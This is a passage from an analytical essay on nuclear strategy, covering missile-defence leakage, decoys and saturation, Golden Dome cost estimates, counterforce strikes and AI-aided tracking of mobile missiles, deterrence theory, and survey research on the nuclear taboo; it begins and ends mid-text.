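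p^N matters most to the country under attack, since one warhead on a large city is a catastrophe, but the average number of warheads that get through matters more to the rest of the world, because the amount of soot depends on how many cities burn. A defence that let through 75 warheads instead of 1,500 would fail to protect the country's citizens but might still save civilisation, provided that the attacker hadn't built more warheads to compensate.

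The formulas also assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. Real failures tend to be correlated, because a software fault or a good decoy that defeats one interceptor will probably defeat the next one too. Correlation makes both complete success and complete failure more likely. In the extreme case, a defence might stop everything in 999 attacks out of 1,000 and nothing in the remaining one. The average is still 1.5 arrivals per attack, but the chance that anything gets through falls from 78 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and when anything does, all 1,500 warheads arrive.

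Failures that share a cause reduce the benefit of firing several interceptors at one warhead. If each interceptor hits 55 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, four of them will stop the warhead 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.45⁴). If all the failures have the same cause, four interceptors will stop it only 55 per cent of the time, the same as one.

### Decoys and saturation

The most thorough recent public assessment is the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), written by a group of physicists and engineers. It examines whether the United States could stop one North Korean intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), or ten fired in quick succession, at any time in the next 15 years. It does not cover Russia and China, whose missiles are more numerous and harder to stop.

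An ICBM flies in three phases, and each presents a different problem:

| Phase | Duration | Main problem for the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Boost: the engines burn | 3 to 5 minutes | Getting an interceptor close enough in time |
| Midcourse: the warhead coasts through space | 20 to 30 minutes | Telling the warhead from decoys |
| Terminal: the warhead re-enters the atmosphere | Under a minute | Each interceptor site protects only a small area |

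The midcourse phase gives the defender the most time, so the present American system operates then. But space has no air to slow light objects down, so a balloon of metal-coated plastic follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The attacker can release many balloons and put the real warhead inside one of them. They may all look alike to a radar or a heat sensor. The balloons fall behind only when they meet the atmosphere, in roughly the last ten seconds before the warhead explodes.

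An attacker can also disrupt the defender's sensors. A 1-megaton explosion 400 kilometres up would create a cloud of electrically charged gas more than 400 kilometres wide, and radars would have difficulty tracking anything behind it. The study group concluded that North Korea could do this with technology already within its reach.

An attacker can overwhelm a defense simply by sending more objects than the defender can engage, a tactic called saturation. The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors, and operators would fire four or five at each object they couldn't rule out as a warhead. At four per object, one missile carrying a warhead and ten convincing balloons would use up all 44.

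Successes against shorter-range missiles don't carry over well to ICBMs. In April 2024 Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel, with advance warning. About half failed on their own, and the defenders intercepted an estimated 60 to 80 per cent of the rest. That was enough against conventional explosives aimed at air bases. ICBM warheads move more than twice as fast, and if ten nuclear warheads were aimed at ten cities and defenders intercepted 80 per cent, two cities would still be destroyed on average.

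### What it costs to add one more interceptor

Each current American interceptor cost about $70 million, so firing four at one target costs about $280 million, even if the target is a decoy balloon. Their replacement, the Next Generation Interceptor, will cost more than half a billion dollars each.

In 1985, Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser to President Ronald Reagan, said that a missile defence would have to work, survive an attack on itself, and cost less to expand than the missiles and decoys needed to overcome the expansion. If expanding the defence costs more, the rival can match each step by spending less than the stronger side, and a stronger economy helps only as long as the rival can't afford to keep up.

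Interceptors in orbit are the clearest case. They would hit missiles in the boost phase, before any decoys came out, and could reach launch sites deep inside a hostile country. But satellites in low orbits keep moving, so nearly all of them are over the wrong part of the Earth when a missile takes off. The American Physical Society's group estimated how many the United States would need if they fired almost automatically:

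| North Korean missile | Engine burns for | To stop one | To stop ten at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | 289 seconds | 400 | 4,000 |
| Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | about 170 seconds | 1,600 | 16,000 |

Allowing 30 seconds to decide whether to fire raises the last figure to 36,000. These numbers are minimums, because they leave out the defence of Alaska and of northern cities in the rest of the country. The system also does badly on Nitze's cost condition, because the United States must add about 1,600 satellites for every extra solid-fuel missile that North Korea can launch in the same salvo. Launches have become much cheaper, which helps the defender, but the study group was unsure how much of that saving would carry over to interceptors.

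### From Star Wars to Golden Dome

American governments have been trying to block a nuclear attack since 1957, at a total cost of more than $400 billion in 2020 prices. The most ambitious attempt was Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative of 1983, which critics called "Star Wars". It was meant to protect the whole country against a large-scale attack, using defenses based partly in space. The Clinton administration ended it ten years and $30 billion later, according to Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Estimated To Cost $1.2 Trillion, New Report Reveals* (2026).

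The present ground-based system had a narrower aim. President George W. Bush wanted protection against a few missiles from North Korea, Iran or Iraq, and in 2002 he withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited such defences. The military began putting interceptors into silos in 2004, most of them before their design had passed an intercept test.

Since 1999 the system has hit its target in 11 of 20 tests, and the conditions were favorable. Only two of the tests used targets with the range of an ICBM, and in every successful test the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background. The testers made any decoys much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to recognise the difference. They have never tried the system against several missiles at once.

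The Pentagon's own testing office, DOT&E, is more positive. In *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, its review of the 2025 fiscal year, it says the ground-based system has demonstrated that it can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. This is compatible with the physicists' verdict, since they expect an attacker to use better decoys. DOT&E also complained that adversaries are developing missiles faster than the military can build realistic targets for its tests. In the system's one flight test against an ICBM-like target that year, in June 2025, a new radar tracked the target but the interception was simulated. The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the programme, disputed the first version of the physicists' study (Breaking Defense, *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats*, 2022).

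The Next Generation Interceptor should carry several "kill vehicles", the parts that steer into a target, so each rocket can engage more objects. It is about 18 months late. Defense One (2026) reported in August that its maker, Lockheed Martin, still expects to deliver it by 2030.

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a far larger system, which he later named Golden Dome. It is meant to counter Russian and Chinese missiles as well as North Korean ones, and he promised that it would end the missile threat to the United States "forever", as Moric (2025), in *Dome of Delusion*, noted. The price is in dispute:

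| Estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, May 2025 | $175 billion | The whole programme |
| Pentagon, April 2026 | $185 billion | The whole programme |
| Congressional Budget Office, May 2026 | $1.2 trillion | 20 years of a system that would fit Trump's order |
| American Enterprise Institute | $3.6 trillion | 20 years of a larger system |

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) had to devise its own design for the Golden Dome missile defence system because the Pentagon has published so little about the real one. Interceptors in space account for about 70 per cent of the purchase costs. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*, the CBO assumed 7,800 of them at $22 million each. They would have to fly so low that air resistance would bring them down after five years, so the Space Force would need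 nearly 1,600 replacements every year. This layer would cost about $720 billion over two decades.

Those 7,800 satellites could engage only ten missiles at a time, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. That works out at $72 billion for each of the ten missiles, far more than any country pays for an ICBM. The CBO also expected that a large Russian or Chinese attack could overwhelm the whole system. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research group, calculated that coming close to stopping everything would take up to 85,400 space interceptors and $6 trillion for that layer alone, as reported in Wilkins (2026), *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome*.

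General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, replied that the CBO had estimated the cost of a different system from the one he is building. He may well be right. He has told Congress that he doesn't yet know whether anyone can make space interceptors affordably in large numbers, and that "if we cannot do it affordably, we will not go into production". The programme has awarded twelve companies contracts worth up to $3.2 billion for prototypes, and its expected completion date has slipped by seven years to 2035, according to MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years*. By early October 2026 Congress had not passed the bill to fund the programme in 2027, and officials would not say which cities the system would cover, according to the blog post *A Missile Shield for All Americans, Subject to Classification* (2026). Dropping the space interceptors would lower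 the price, but it would also remove the main hope of hitting missiles before they release their decoys.

### The case for a limited defence

The leakage table shows that defence works much better against small attacks. Against ten warheads, a defence that stops each with 95 per cent probability has a 60 per cent chance of stopping them all. Against one warhead, it has a 95 per cent chance and could save a million lives. For this reason, American governments sought for decades to defend only against small attacks. Trachtenberg, who favours a stronger defence, describes in *Defending America* (2025) how the Obama administration kept to this limit and chose not to build defences against Russia or China.

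Supporters say a limited defence could stop a missile launched by accident or without permission. They also say it could make small threats less credible, because a government that can't rely on two or three missiles getting through would have to fire many and risk much heavier retaliation. At an April 2026 hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee, a supporter of Golden Dome listed accidental, unauthorised and coercive attacks among those it should stop. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* says a defence gives leaders time and options in a crisis. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* also supports better defences, arguing that even a moderate attack would overwhelm the current 44 interceptors.

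These arguments are reasonable, but they depend on a value of p that nobody has demonstrated. A Russian missile launched by mistake would still carry whatever decoys its makers had put on board. North Korea has a strong reason to develop decoys because the American system is so weak against them. The country has already practised breaking up a rocket stage in flight, which creates confusing debris.

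Limited defences also prompt countries they are not aimed at to build new weapons. Chinese and Russian planners have to consider what American defences might become in twenty years, so they respond now. China is building hundreds of new missile silos. Russia has announced a nuclear-powered underwater drone and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, neither of which would travel through space. The American Physical Society's group pointed out that a defence gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect, but provokes an arms race immediately.

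### Destroying the weapons first

The other way to block an attack is a counterforce strike on the opponent's weapons. The side that strikes first has to destroy all of them, because the victim can retaliate with only a few surviving warheads.

For most of the Cold War, destroying a large nuclear arsenal before it could be used seemed hopeless. Keir Lieber of Georgetown University and Daryl Press of Dartmouth College argued in 2017 that technology had made it more feasible. Their summary, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, describes three ways to protect nuclear forces: put them in reinforced silos, hide them, or have so many that some will survive. Accurate missiles make silos less protective, better sensors make hiding harder, and reductions since the Cold War have left fewer weapons to survive a strike.

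Their most striking figures concern silos. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a reinforced silo. By 2017 the chance was about 90 per cent. Accuracy matters so much because the reach of a blast grows only with the cube root of the yield. In the usual formula, the chance of destroying a target is

1 − 0.5^((R/C)²)

where R is the distance at which the explosion can destroy the target, and C is the radius of the circle around the aiming point in which half the warheads land. To get from 9 to 90 per cent, R/C has to increase about fivefold. An engineer could do that by making the missile five times as accurate, or by making the bomb about 120 times as powerful.

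The improvement transforms an attack on 200 silos, a number that Lieber and Press use as an example. If the attempts are independent, these are the silos that would survive on average:

| Warheads fired at each silo | 9% chance each (1985) | 90% chance each (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 20 |
| 2 | 166 | 2 |
| 3 | 151 | 0.2 |

Using three warheads per silo would take 600 warheads, about a third of what the United States has deployed. Lieber and Press inferred that further cuts in nuclear arsenals could be dangerous because they would leave fewer targets for a surprise attack. They also thought the strongest countries could still protect their forces, while weaker ones would struggle. If so, relative strength matters again, though only between a strong nuclear power and a weak one. Even a strong power would have to destroy the silos before the other side launched the missiles in them.

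### Submarines and trucks

Silos don't move, and anyone with a satellite can find them. Submarines and truck-mounted missiles are harder to find. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical reason to think that American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable. A single American missile submarine usually carries 80 to 100 warheads, so an attacker who destroyed every silo and bomber base but missed one submarine would have failed. Lieber and Press could point out that the United States had at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, so submarines are not automatically safe in the ocean. But that was a leading navy tracking a weaker one, which doesn't show that anyone could do the same to the American fleet.

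Missile trucks are easier to see than submarines, but they can drive away. During the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition controlled the air but still had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles.

An attacker needs far more warheads to destroy mobile missile launchers if it cannot track them as they move. Suppose it knows only where a launcher was when the attacking missile took off, and the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. At 40 kilometres an hour, the launcher could by then be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. A 90-kiloton warhead destroys ordinary houses over about 31 square kilometres. If a blast that strong also disables a launcher, the attacker needs about 40 warheads to cover the whole area. China had 112 mobile ICBMs by a 2023 count, so destroying them this way would take about 4,500 warheads, more than the American stockpile.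 The attacker would need fewer if the launchers had to stay on roads. If it can track each launcher until the missile arrives and steer the missile to it, one or two warheads per launcher are enough.

In 2025 and 2026, the debate turned to whether AI could provide that kind of tracking. Lieber and Press had already listed AI among the technologies that would make better sensors more useful. A mobile missile leaves many small traces, such as radio signals, support vehicles and tracks near a garage. Satellites, drones and ground sensors now collect more data than human analysts can review. AI systems can compare every new image with earlier ones and combine it with other signals around the clock.

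The main objection is that software can't recover a signal that no sensor picked up. Seawater blocks light and most radio waves within a short distance, so searchers must rely largely on sound, which is hard to pick out from the noise of the ocean. AI can help with that too, and might help engineers design better sensors, but the volume of water to search is vast. Clouds, tunnels and gaps between satellite passes also limit searches on land, though less severely. The hiding side can also use AI, for example to learn which of its habits give it away or to create convincing false trails.

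The tracking would also have to be nearly perfect. If an attacker can locate and destroy each of China's 112 launchers with 99 per cent probability, at least one still has a 68 per cent chance of surviving. No attacker could rehearse such a strike on the real forces, and one wrong assumption about how crews behave could make the search fail for all the launchers at once. According to *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, optimists argue that even a vulnerable arsenal deters attack, because a small chance of retaliation is frightening enough.

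A missile defence that would be useless against a full attack could be quite effective against what remains of an arsenal after a first strike. If the attacker also has interceptors that stop 80 per cent of the warheads fired back, and each launcher carries one warhead, the chance that no warhead gets through rises from 32 to 80 per cent. Chinese planners therefore have grounds to worry about American interceptors even if those interceptors could never stop a first strike by China. An American president might still be unwilling to accept the remaining one-in-five chance of losing a city.

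AI tracking seems more likely to threaten small land-based forces, such as North Korea's, than large fleets of quiet submarines. It could help a strong state disarm a weak one, but it wouldn't let a majority disarm Russia or the United States. Lieber and Press made much the same distinction before the recent progress in AI, which has probably widened the gap between the two kinds of force.

### What happens when both sides spend more

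Whether a technology favours offence or defence can depend on how much both sides invest in it. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) used simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks and found that growing investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

Software shows why. Suppose that a program has ten hidden flaws, and that attacker and defender each find any given flaw with probability x. The attacker gets in by finding a flaw that the defender has missed. For each flaw the chance of this is x(1 − x), and the chance that the attacker finds at least one is

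1 − (1 − x(1 − x))¹⁰

When both sides make little effort and x is 1 per cent, the attacker succeeds about 10 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent the attacker succeeds 94 per cent of the time, because each side has found many flaws that the other missed. At 99 per cent the figure falls back to about 10 per cent, because the defender has repaired nearly every flaw. An invasion can work in a similar way. When both armies are small, the defender can't guard a long border and the invader slips through the gaps, but with enough soldiers the defender can guard the whole border.

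In both cases the defender later gains the advantage because the number of openings is limited. Missile defence has no such limit, since every additional warhead is a new opening. Suppose a defender fires 400 interceptors at 100 warheads, four at each, and each interceptor hits 55 per cent of the time. About 4 warheads would get through. If both sides doubled their forces, there would still be four interceptors per warhead, but about 8 warheads would get through. To keep the number at 4, the defender would need about 970 interceptors, nearly two and a half times the original 400. When both sides spend more, the defender therefore ends up worse off, unless a treaty or lack of money limits the number of warheads.

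There may well be a limit to how well a country can hide mobile missiles, which would help a rival that wants to strike first. A country has only so many roads, tunnels and garages. Once the rival's sensors watch all of them continuously, moving the same launchers more often does little to protect them. The country could add launchers, use decoys or move the missiles to sea, but these options are much cheaper for a large state than for a small one.

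## If attacks cannot be blocked, why has nobody used the weapons since 1945?

A government that can't block a nuclear attack can still try to deter one by threatening to punish the attacker. Nuclear states have relied on deterrence for most of the period since 1945, and none has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Scholars disagree about how much of that record is due to deterrence.

### What an attacker has to weigh

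An attacker who thinks about consequences will hold back when

p × C > G

Here p is the probability that the victim retaliates, C is the harm retaliation would do to the attacker, and G is what the attacker would gain. All three are the attacker's estimates, so a leader who misjudges them may attack even when the threat of retaliation is real.

Suppose a government would gain 10 points by using nuclear weapons to seize a neighbour's province, but would lose 1,000 points if the neighbour destroyed its main cities in return. It will hold back if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 1 per cent (10 ÷ 1,000). A threat can therefore work even if it is hard to believe. A country that has already lost its cities gains little by killing millions of people on the other side, so an attacker may well doubt that it would retaliate. But the attacker would have to be 99 per cent sure of this for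 the attack to be worth the risk.

The same sum shows where deterrence fails. The table uses invented numbers for four attackers.

| Attacker | Gain (G) | Chance of retaliation (p) | Cost of retaliation (C) | p × C | Holds back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government that values its cities | 10 | 50% | 1,000 | 500 | Yes |
| Group that doesn't mind dying | 10 | 50% | 0 | 0 | No |
| Attacker the victim can't identify | 10 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 5 | No |
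| Government that expects an attack anyway | 500 | 90% | 400 | 360 | No |

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the few actors who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. He expects any large population to contain some people who would cause mass destruction out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. He also thinks that the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, which both sought nuclear weapons, would probably have used them. A head of state can come close to this position too, for example a dictator who expects to die in a coup next week and so has little left that others can threaten.

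Deterrence may fail if the victim can't identify the attacker. Satellites can detect where a missile was launched, but not who sent a bomb hidden in a shipping container. Investigators could analyse the debris for clues to the origin of the fissile material, so a state that gave a bomb to terrorists couldn't count on staying hidden. But the analysis would take time, and the victim might still not be sure enough to retaliate.

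A government with nothing to gain from conquest may still attack if it expects to be attacked. In this example, it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival will strike first, in which case it would lose 1,000 points, so its average loss from waiting is 500 points. If it strikes first, it destroys much of the rival's arsenal, and the remaining weapons can do only 400 points of damage. With a 90 per cent chance of retaliation, its average loss from attacking is 360 points. Attacking therefore leads to a smaller average loss than waiting whenever the government puts the chance of an enemy attack above 36 per cent.

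### Reciprocal fear and the second strike

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling described how this kind of fear can build up between two sides that both want peace. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder may worry that the burglar will shoot out of fear, and the burglar may worry that the householder is thinking exactly that. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

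Two governments with the 36 per cent threshold could get into the same trouble. Suppose each first puts the chance of an enemy attack at 20 per cent, so neither wants to strike. A border clash raises one side's estimate to 30 per cent. The other side sees that its rival is now closer to striking and raises its own estimate, which alarms the first side further. Both estimates can pass 36 per cent even though each government only wants to survive.

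The remedy is a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. If the rival's weapons would survive a first strike and do the full 1,000 points of damage, the threshold in the example rises from 36 to 90 per cent. If retaliation is also certain, striking first is never the better choice, however frightened the government is. When both sides have a second-strike capability, each can destroy the other no matter who attacks first, a situation called mutual assured destruction. It is the model for recent proposals about "mutual assured AI malfunction".

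According to Bostrom, nuclear strategists widely believe that both superpowers had reasonably secure second-strike forces by the mid-1960s. Before then, American war plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis. Missile submarines did the most to make second-strike forces secure. The United States also briefly kept some of its bombers in the air at all times, but this was expensive and made accidents more likely. Large numbers of missiles in reinforced silos could also protect a country's ability to retaliate, but they gave it more weapons for a first strike, which frightened the other side.

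Once a country can retaliate, further weapons add little deterrence. In the late 1960s the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, published estimates of the damage that one-megaton American warheads would do to the Soviet Union. Four hundred would kill about 30 per cent of the population and destroy 76 per cent of industry. Doubling the number to 800 would raise those figures only to 39 and 77 per cent. The extra warheads would hardly change a Soviet leader's decision about whether to attack, since 400 were already far more than enough to deter him.

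### A world in which striking first is safe

Second-strike capability depends on physical facts that could have been different. Bostrom imagines a "safe first strike" world in which submarines are easy to track, missile launches are hard to detect, and warheads are so fragile that one explosion destroys others over a much wider area. Neither superpower could then have protected its arsenal. The side that struck first would have suffered relatively little damage, or at least expected to, since Cold War planners largely ignored nuclear winter.

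In Nick Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, the danger comes from the rare person with very unusual motives, because millions of people have the means. In his "safe first strike" scenario, only a few governments have the means, but an ordinary, cautious leader has a strong reason to attack. Making the leaders kinder would help only if each also trusted the others to be kind. The hope that good actors can outmatch bad ones is little use here, because war could start without a bad actor.

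Better sensors and AI have moved the real world somewhat in this direction for small land-based arsenals, but apparently not for the largest powers' submarines.

### Deterrence as a repeated game

The condition p × C > G describes a single decision, but rival governments face the choice every year. Giacomello and Lambertini (2016), in *Defensive Weapons and Star Wars*, modelled it as a game between two countries that goes on indefinitely. In any single round, each country does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both prefer peace to mutual attack. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Over many rounds, the countries can keep the peace by agreeing that any attack will bring one round of severe punishment. They stay peaceful if

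gain from attacking ≤ δ × loss from the punishment

where δ is the weight a government gives to the next round compared with the present one. A government with a δ of 1 cares about both equally, and one with a δ of 0 doesn't care about the future at all.

In the model, the gain is proportional to z²/4 and the loss to z, so the condition becomes δ ≥ z/4. Here z measures how much a country benefits from hitting the other, compared with the harm it suffers from an equally strong hit. If z is 1, peace lasts if both governments give the next round at least a quarter of the weight they give the current one.

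Giacomello and Lambertini then added missile defences. If both countries have equally good shields, the gain from attacking and the loss from punishment shrink by the same factor, so the condition does not change. If only one country has a shield, it has less punishment to fear and needs a higher δ to stay peaceful. A one-sided shield therefore makes war more likely in their model, which supports the Chinese and Russian complaint about American defences. Other game theorists have reached the opposite conclusion with different assumptions, for instance that a shield strengthens the deterrent of a country that only wants to defend itself. The model also assumes that both countries survive to play the next round, which is doubtful after a large nuclear war.

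### Do good actors with bombs restrain bad ones?

Deterrence might seem to show that relative strength still matters. If well-meaning states keep hostile ones in check by threatening them, the well-meaning majority can be hopeful as long as it is well armed.

This is partly true. A country that cannot punish a nuclear attacker, and has no ally to do it, has to rely on the attacker's conscience or lack of interest. A strong nuclear state might also be able to disarm a weak one. But deterrence, unlike a contest of strength, can also restrain the stronger side.

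Deterrence protects the weak from the strong about as well as it protects the strong from the weak. If a surprise American attack destroyed 95 per cent of North Korea's 60 or so warheads, about three would remain, and a president would have to consider losing Seoul, Tokyo or an American city. North Korea got this protection without matching the United States, because it only had to make the likely punishment larger than anything the United States could gain by attacking.

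Deterrence also protects aggressors. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies sent weapons but not troops, and fear of nuclear war was one of the main reasons. They held back from using their full strength even though their combined economy is far larger than Russia's.

Finally, more strength does not deter attackers whom nobody can punish. If the one destructive actor in the earlier example doesn't fear the consequences, 198 careful actors deter it no better than 99. Where attacks cannot be blocked, arms restrain people only by threatening punishment, which works only on those who have something to lose and can be found.

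### Rival explanations of the record

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, had the most confidence in deterrence. He argued from 1981 onwards that the slow spread of nuclear weapons to more states might make the world safer. In a conventional war, leaders can convince themselves that they will win easily. They cannot do that when a few surviving warheads could destroy their capital, so even poorly informed or reckless leaders become careful. The best evidence for Waltz is that the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly on a large scale, despite four decades of hostility.

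His explanation works less well for wars against countries that couldn't retaliate. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union failed in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons. Fear of the opponent's allies may explain part of this, but probably not all of it.

The American political scientist Nina Tannenwald explains such cases by a "nuclear taboo", a widely shared belief that using the weapons is simply wrong. She traced American decisions in the Korean War, the Vietnam War and the 1991 Gulf War, and found that officials increasingly treated nuclear use as something a civilised country doesn't do. In 1953 the Eisenhower administration discussed the taboo as an obstacle it wanted to remove, which is good evidence that the taboo already had some force. On a related view, non-use is a tradition that states keep up mainly because they fear for their reputation and don't want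 to set a precedent.

Others think that the weapons aren't very useful. John Mueller, of Ohio State University, argued that nuclear weapons were largely irrelevant to the long peace, because memories of the Second World War would have kept the great powers from fighting again without them. The historian Ward Wilson reexamined the case that seems to prove their usefulness, the Japanese surrender of August 1945. In *The Winning Weapon?* (2007) he argued that Japan's leaders had two plans for getting better terms: to have the Soviet Union mediate, or to make an American invasion so bloody that Washington would compromise. Both plans could still have worked after Hiroshima, he argued, but not after the Soviet Union attacked. Historians still dispute this, since the Hiroshima bomb, the Soviet attack and the Nagasaki bomb all came within four days.

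Vietnam provides some support for Mueller and Wilson. In 1967, four scientists who advised the Pentagon examined whether small nuclear weapons would help there. They concluded that the weapons would do little against scattered forces in the jungle, and that American bases would be much better targets if the other side ever obtained nuclear weapons. Their argument was partly about usefulness and partly about deterrence, which are hard to separate because a weapon that invites retaliation is also less useful.

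The French scholar Benoît Pelopidas emphasises luck. He argues that in some crises nobody had enough control to prevent a nuclear explosion, and that the reasons none occurred had little to do with anyone's policy. If so, leaders and analysts are wrong to treat the absence of nuclear war as proof that deterrence works. Bostrom notes that archives opened since the Cold War contain many alarming incidents, but that scholars disagree about how close the world came to nuclear war. Luck can't be the full explanation, because it could only have been enough if something else kept dangerous situations rare. But it could explain why the other restraints didn't have to be perfect.

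### Testing the taboo with surveys

If people obey a taboo, they should refuse to use nuclear weapons even when it would help them. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested this on the American public. Participants read an invented news story in which al-Qaeda was running a nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria, and chose between a conventional and a nuclear strike on it. Both strikes were expected to kill the same number of civilians. The nuclear strike always had a 90 per cent chance of success, but the researchers varied the conventional strike's chance.

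| Chance that the conventional strike succeeds | Participants who preferred the nuclear strike |
|---|---|
| 90% | 19% |
| 70% | 39% |
| 45% | 51% |

The first row shows that people have some aversion to nuclear weapons. If they had none, about half should have chosen the nuclear strike when it was as effective as the conventional one. But the aversion is too weak to count as a taboo, because much of it disappears when the conventional strike becomes less reliable. Those who opposed nuclear use seemed mainly worried about setting a precedent that other states might follow against the United States or its allies. That concern is closer to a tradition of non-use, and to deterrence, than to moral horror.

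*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) tested a harder case, modelled on President Harry Truman's decision in 1945. In July 2015, a representative sample of Americans read a scenario in which Iran had attacked a US warship and Congress had declared war. The president could send troops to Tehran and lose about 20,000 American lives, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender. Some participants read that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, and others read 2 million.

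About 60 per cent said they would approve if the president ordered the nuclear strike, and the higher death toll made almost no difference. But when participants were asked which option they themselves preferred, a majority chose the bomb that would kill 100,000, while fewer than half chose the one that would kill 2 million, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. A conventional bombing campaign that would kill 100,000 civilians was even more popular than the nuclear strike.

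In August 1945, 85 per cent of Americans approved of the atomic bombings, but by 2015 only 46 per cent thought they were right, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017). Research by Sagan and Valentino suggests that this decline, which many people had taken as a sign of a growing taboo, happened partly because people no longer have to think about the soldiers who might have died in an invasion.

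### Later surveys

*Kettles of Hawks* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2022) reports survey experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. In all four countries, a majority or nearly a majority supported using nuclear weapons when they were more effective than the alternatives, so Americans are not unusual in this. Support fell when more civilians would die. Israelis were the most willing to support nuclear use and the British the least, with the French and Americans in between.

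In surveys in the United States and India that Schwartz (2024) describes in Lawfare, between 37 and 54 per cent of respondents supported nuclear use. Support was no lower when an allied or partner country used the weapons than when the respondents' own country did. Schwartz cites a 1950 prediction by the National Security Council that foreigners would be proportionately more critical than Americans of a nuclear war against the Soviet Union. Going by his surveys, a government that used nuclear weapons might face less outrage from friendly publics than the taboo theory implies.

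*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) is the most detailed follow-up to the Iran scenario. In 2024, the researchers gave 2,957 Americans versions of the scenario that differed in how many US soldiers would die if the ground war continued. Participants chose between continuing the ground war and launching a single nuclear strike that would prevent any further American losses.

| Expected US deaths in the ground war | Preferred a strike killing 100,000 | Preferred a strike killing 2 million |
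|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 40,000 | 50% | 35.9% |

Even when only 100 American soldiers were at risk, more than 20 per cent of participants chose a nuclear strike. Support also depended heavily on the options presented. Of the participants who first saw only the strike that would kill 2 million people, 27.6 per cent chose it. When the researchers added a strike that would kill 100,000, total support for nuclear use rose to 40 per cent, because many people who had rejected the larger strike thought the smaller one reasonable by comparison. An adviser could produce the same effect, even by accident, when drawing up a president's list of options.

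These figures are still lower than Sagan and Valentino's. About 70 per cent of all answers favoured continuing the ground war. The participants came from an online panel rather than a representative sample, and had to choose an option rather than say whether they would approve of it. The difference therefore doesn't show that Americans became more cautious between 2015 and 2024.

Some arguments reduce Americans' support for using nuclear weapons. In 2025 Sagan and Valentino gave Americans arguments for and against nuclear use together, as in a real public debate. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* reports that warnings that other states might follow the American example lowered support even after people had read the counterarguments. Moral and legal arguments had much smaller effects. Political Violence at a Glance's *Do Americans Support Using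 Nuclear Weapons Because They Don’t Understand the Consequences?* reports that concrete descriptions of injuries and radiation sickness also make Americans significantly less willing to use the weapons.

The surveys weaken the claim that most citizens find nuclear use unthinkable, but they don't refute Tannenwald, whose evidence concerns officials. Officials responsible for the decision may be more cautious than survey respondents. *Nuclear Shibboleths* calls the survey evidence impressive but contested, and criticises the theory behind it. The scenarios also leave out deterrence. Iran and al-Qaeda had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the results are most relevant to wars like Vietnam, and much less to a confrontation between Washington and Moscow. If public disapproval isn't a strong restraint, a non-nuclear country at war with a nuclear one depends on its opponent's caution, its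 opponent's other options, or its own allies.

### Ukraine and Kashmir

Two recent conflicts are a more realistic test of these explanations. Russian President Vladimir Putin has made repeated nuclear threats since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In the second half of that year, when Russian forces were retreating, the US government believed Russia was on the brink of using a tactical nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons*. Russia didn't use one, even though Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and later occupied some Russian territory.

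The other conflict began in April 2025, when gunmen killed 26 civilians in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and on 7 May launched air strikes deeper into the country than those of 2019. Pakistan hit back, and both sides escalated for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire.

Each school of thought can fit both conflicts into its account:

| Explanation | Ukraine since 2022 | India and Pakistan in 2025 |
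|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Russian weapons kept NATO troops out, and fear of the American response kept Russia from going nuclear | Neither side invaded, and both stopped within days |
| Taboo | Russia would have lost support abroad, including from China and India | Both governments kept to conventional weapons |
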